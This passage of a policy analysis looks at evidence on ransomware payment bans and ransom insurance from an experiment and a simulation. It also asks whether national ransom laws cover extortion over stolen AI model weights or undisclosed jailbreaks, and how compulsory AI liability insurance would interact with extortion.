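Without such data, some economists have turned to laboratory experiments. Breig and colleagues' second experiment compares "sophisticated" insurance, compensation for victims and a ban on payments. They planned to recruit 180 to 240 people, 60 to 80 for each policy. Participants play in pairs for 35 rounds, and the researchers discard the first five. They measure whether attackers attack, whether victims keep their data, and how much victims have left.

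The ban in this experiment blocks only some ransoms, and the software varies the chance that it does so, much as enforcement varies between countries. Suppose a victim would pay $18 and the attacker can get $6 elsewhere for the data. If the ban blocks half of all payments, the attacker expects $12 per attack and will attack only if that covers his costs. Victims lose their data when the ban blocks their payments, so the ban helps victims overall only if it deters enough attackers.

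The design lets attackers choose not to attack, so it can measure deterrence, which the team's earlier experiment could not. But with only two people in each group, it can't show attackers moving from victims banned from paying to other victims. The registry entry, last updated in April 2025, lists no results.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) used a computer simulation instead in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, presented at the USENIX Security conference. It starts with 5,000 firms, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers, each of which always chooses the option with the best expected result for itself. Each round, firms decide how much to spend on security and whether to buy insurance, and gangs pay for attacks that may fail. A firm that spends 1% of its resources on security has a 28% chance of stopping an attack. By the simulation's formula, spending 2% raises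 that to about 52%.

Firms were better off when a rule made them all spend at least 2% on security than when each chose its own best level. Hastings and Sethumadhavan attribute this to poor coordination, because a firm that decides alone ignores how its security affects others. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference. Insurance sold at cost was more attractive to firms but didn't improve the overall result.

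This is decent evidence for security requirements but poor evidence on ransom cover, because the simulated ransom depends only on the victim's size. A firm worth $1 billion pays about $2 million whether or not it is insured, so the simulation can't show whether insurance raises or lowers ransom demands, which is the effect in dispute. The simulated firms are also modelled on the world's 1,000 most valuable companies, so the results are weak evidence about the small firms that a ban might ruin. None of the paper's six studies tests a payment ban, though the code is public and someone could add one.

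### Whether the rules reach AI models

Legislators wrote these rules with encrypted files and leaked records in mind. Whether a rule applies to a stolen AI model depends on who must follow it and how it defines the attack. The table compares extortion by threatening to leak stolen model weights with extortion by threatening to publish a jailbreak that the attacker found through ordinary use of the model. The last two columns are interpretations of the definitions, since no court appears to have ruled on either case.

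| Rule | What triggers it | Payment over stolen weights | Payment to keep a jailbreak secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's ban | Attacker encrypts data and offers to decrypt it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Florida's ban | Attacker introduces software that opens or blocks data, then demands a ransom | Covered if the thief used such software | Probably not covered |
| Britain's planned ban | Ransomware, and reportedly data theft alone | Probably covered if the victim is | Unclear |
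| American sanctions | Recipient is under sanctions | Covered | Covered |
| France's complaint rule | Attack on a computer system | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Australia's reporting duty | Cyber incident followed by a payment | Covered | Unclear |

North Carolina's law applies to the state's public university, whose researchers train AI models. The university could not pay or talk to hackers who encrypted one of those models, but it could do both if they instead copied the model's weights and threatened to publish them.

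According to the law firm Freshfields, the British consultation defined ransomware as malware that blocks access to systems or data, impairs their use, or helps to steal data, followed by a demand. An employee who copied the weights onto a drive, or a thief with a stolen password, might use no malware and so fall outside the definition. The Cabinet Office's 2026 statement again describes ransomware as malicious software, while the BBC's report suggests that the ban will cover data theft in general. Which is right will depend on the wording of the bill. Australia's reporting duty avoids this gap because it extends to data theft accompanied by a demand and a payment, according to the Australian law firm Russell Kennedy. It also counts services as payments, so a developer that bought a thief's silence with free use of its models would have to report that too.

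Most AI developers would fall outside Britain's ban because they are private companies. CircleID reports that the government has not settled which cloud platforms and data centre operators count as critical infrastructure. If the ban covered the operator of a data centre but not the AI company whose model runs there, thieves who took the weights would send their demand to the AI company, which could pay.

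Laws would close most of these gaps if they defined a ransom by the threat, as any payment demanded in return for not damaging, withholding or publishing a victim's systems, data or models. The definition would need an exception for bounties that a developer had offered in advance, or it would also cover payments to honest researchers.

### Compulsory insurance and extortion

Compulsory AI insurance would give legislators another chance to decide who receives insurance payouts. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems carry liability insurance, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. The European Commission left this requirement out of the directive it proposed in 2022, and later withdrew the proposal. Gabriel Weil has since argued for compulsory insurance for AI developers. These proposals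 cover liability to others, and a ransom is the policyholder's own loss, so they would exclude extortion by default.

*Cyber Insurance after the Ransomware Explosion* (Lemnitzer) argues for compulsory cyber insurance, and ordinary cyber policies include ransom cover. If a law required every company to carry at least $1 million of ransom cover, attackers would know that even the smallest victim could pay that much. If the law instead required cover only for the losses from refusing to pay, attackers would know, without seeing any policy, that every victim could afford to refuse.

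A liability insurance mandate can still affect extortion. In the earlier example of stolen weights, $20 million of liability cover lowered the ransom from $30 million to $10 million. A compulsory limit of €1 million would barely lower it. Insurers might also ask to exclude harm caused by criminals. If legislators agreed, injured users would lose that cover and the ransom would return to $30 million.

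A law that required AI developers to carry this insurance could also forbid insurers from paying ransoms under it. The insurer and the developer couldn't agree to waive that ban, as they could a clause in their policy, and the regulator that licenses insurers could check the insurers' accounts for ransom payments.
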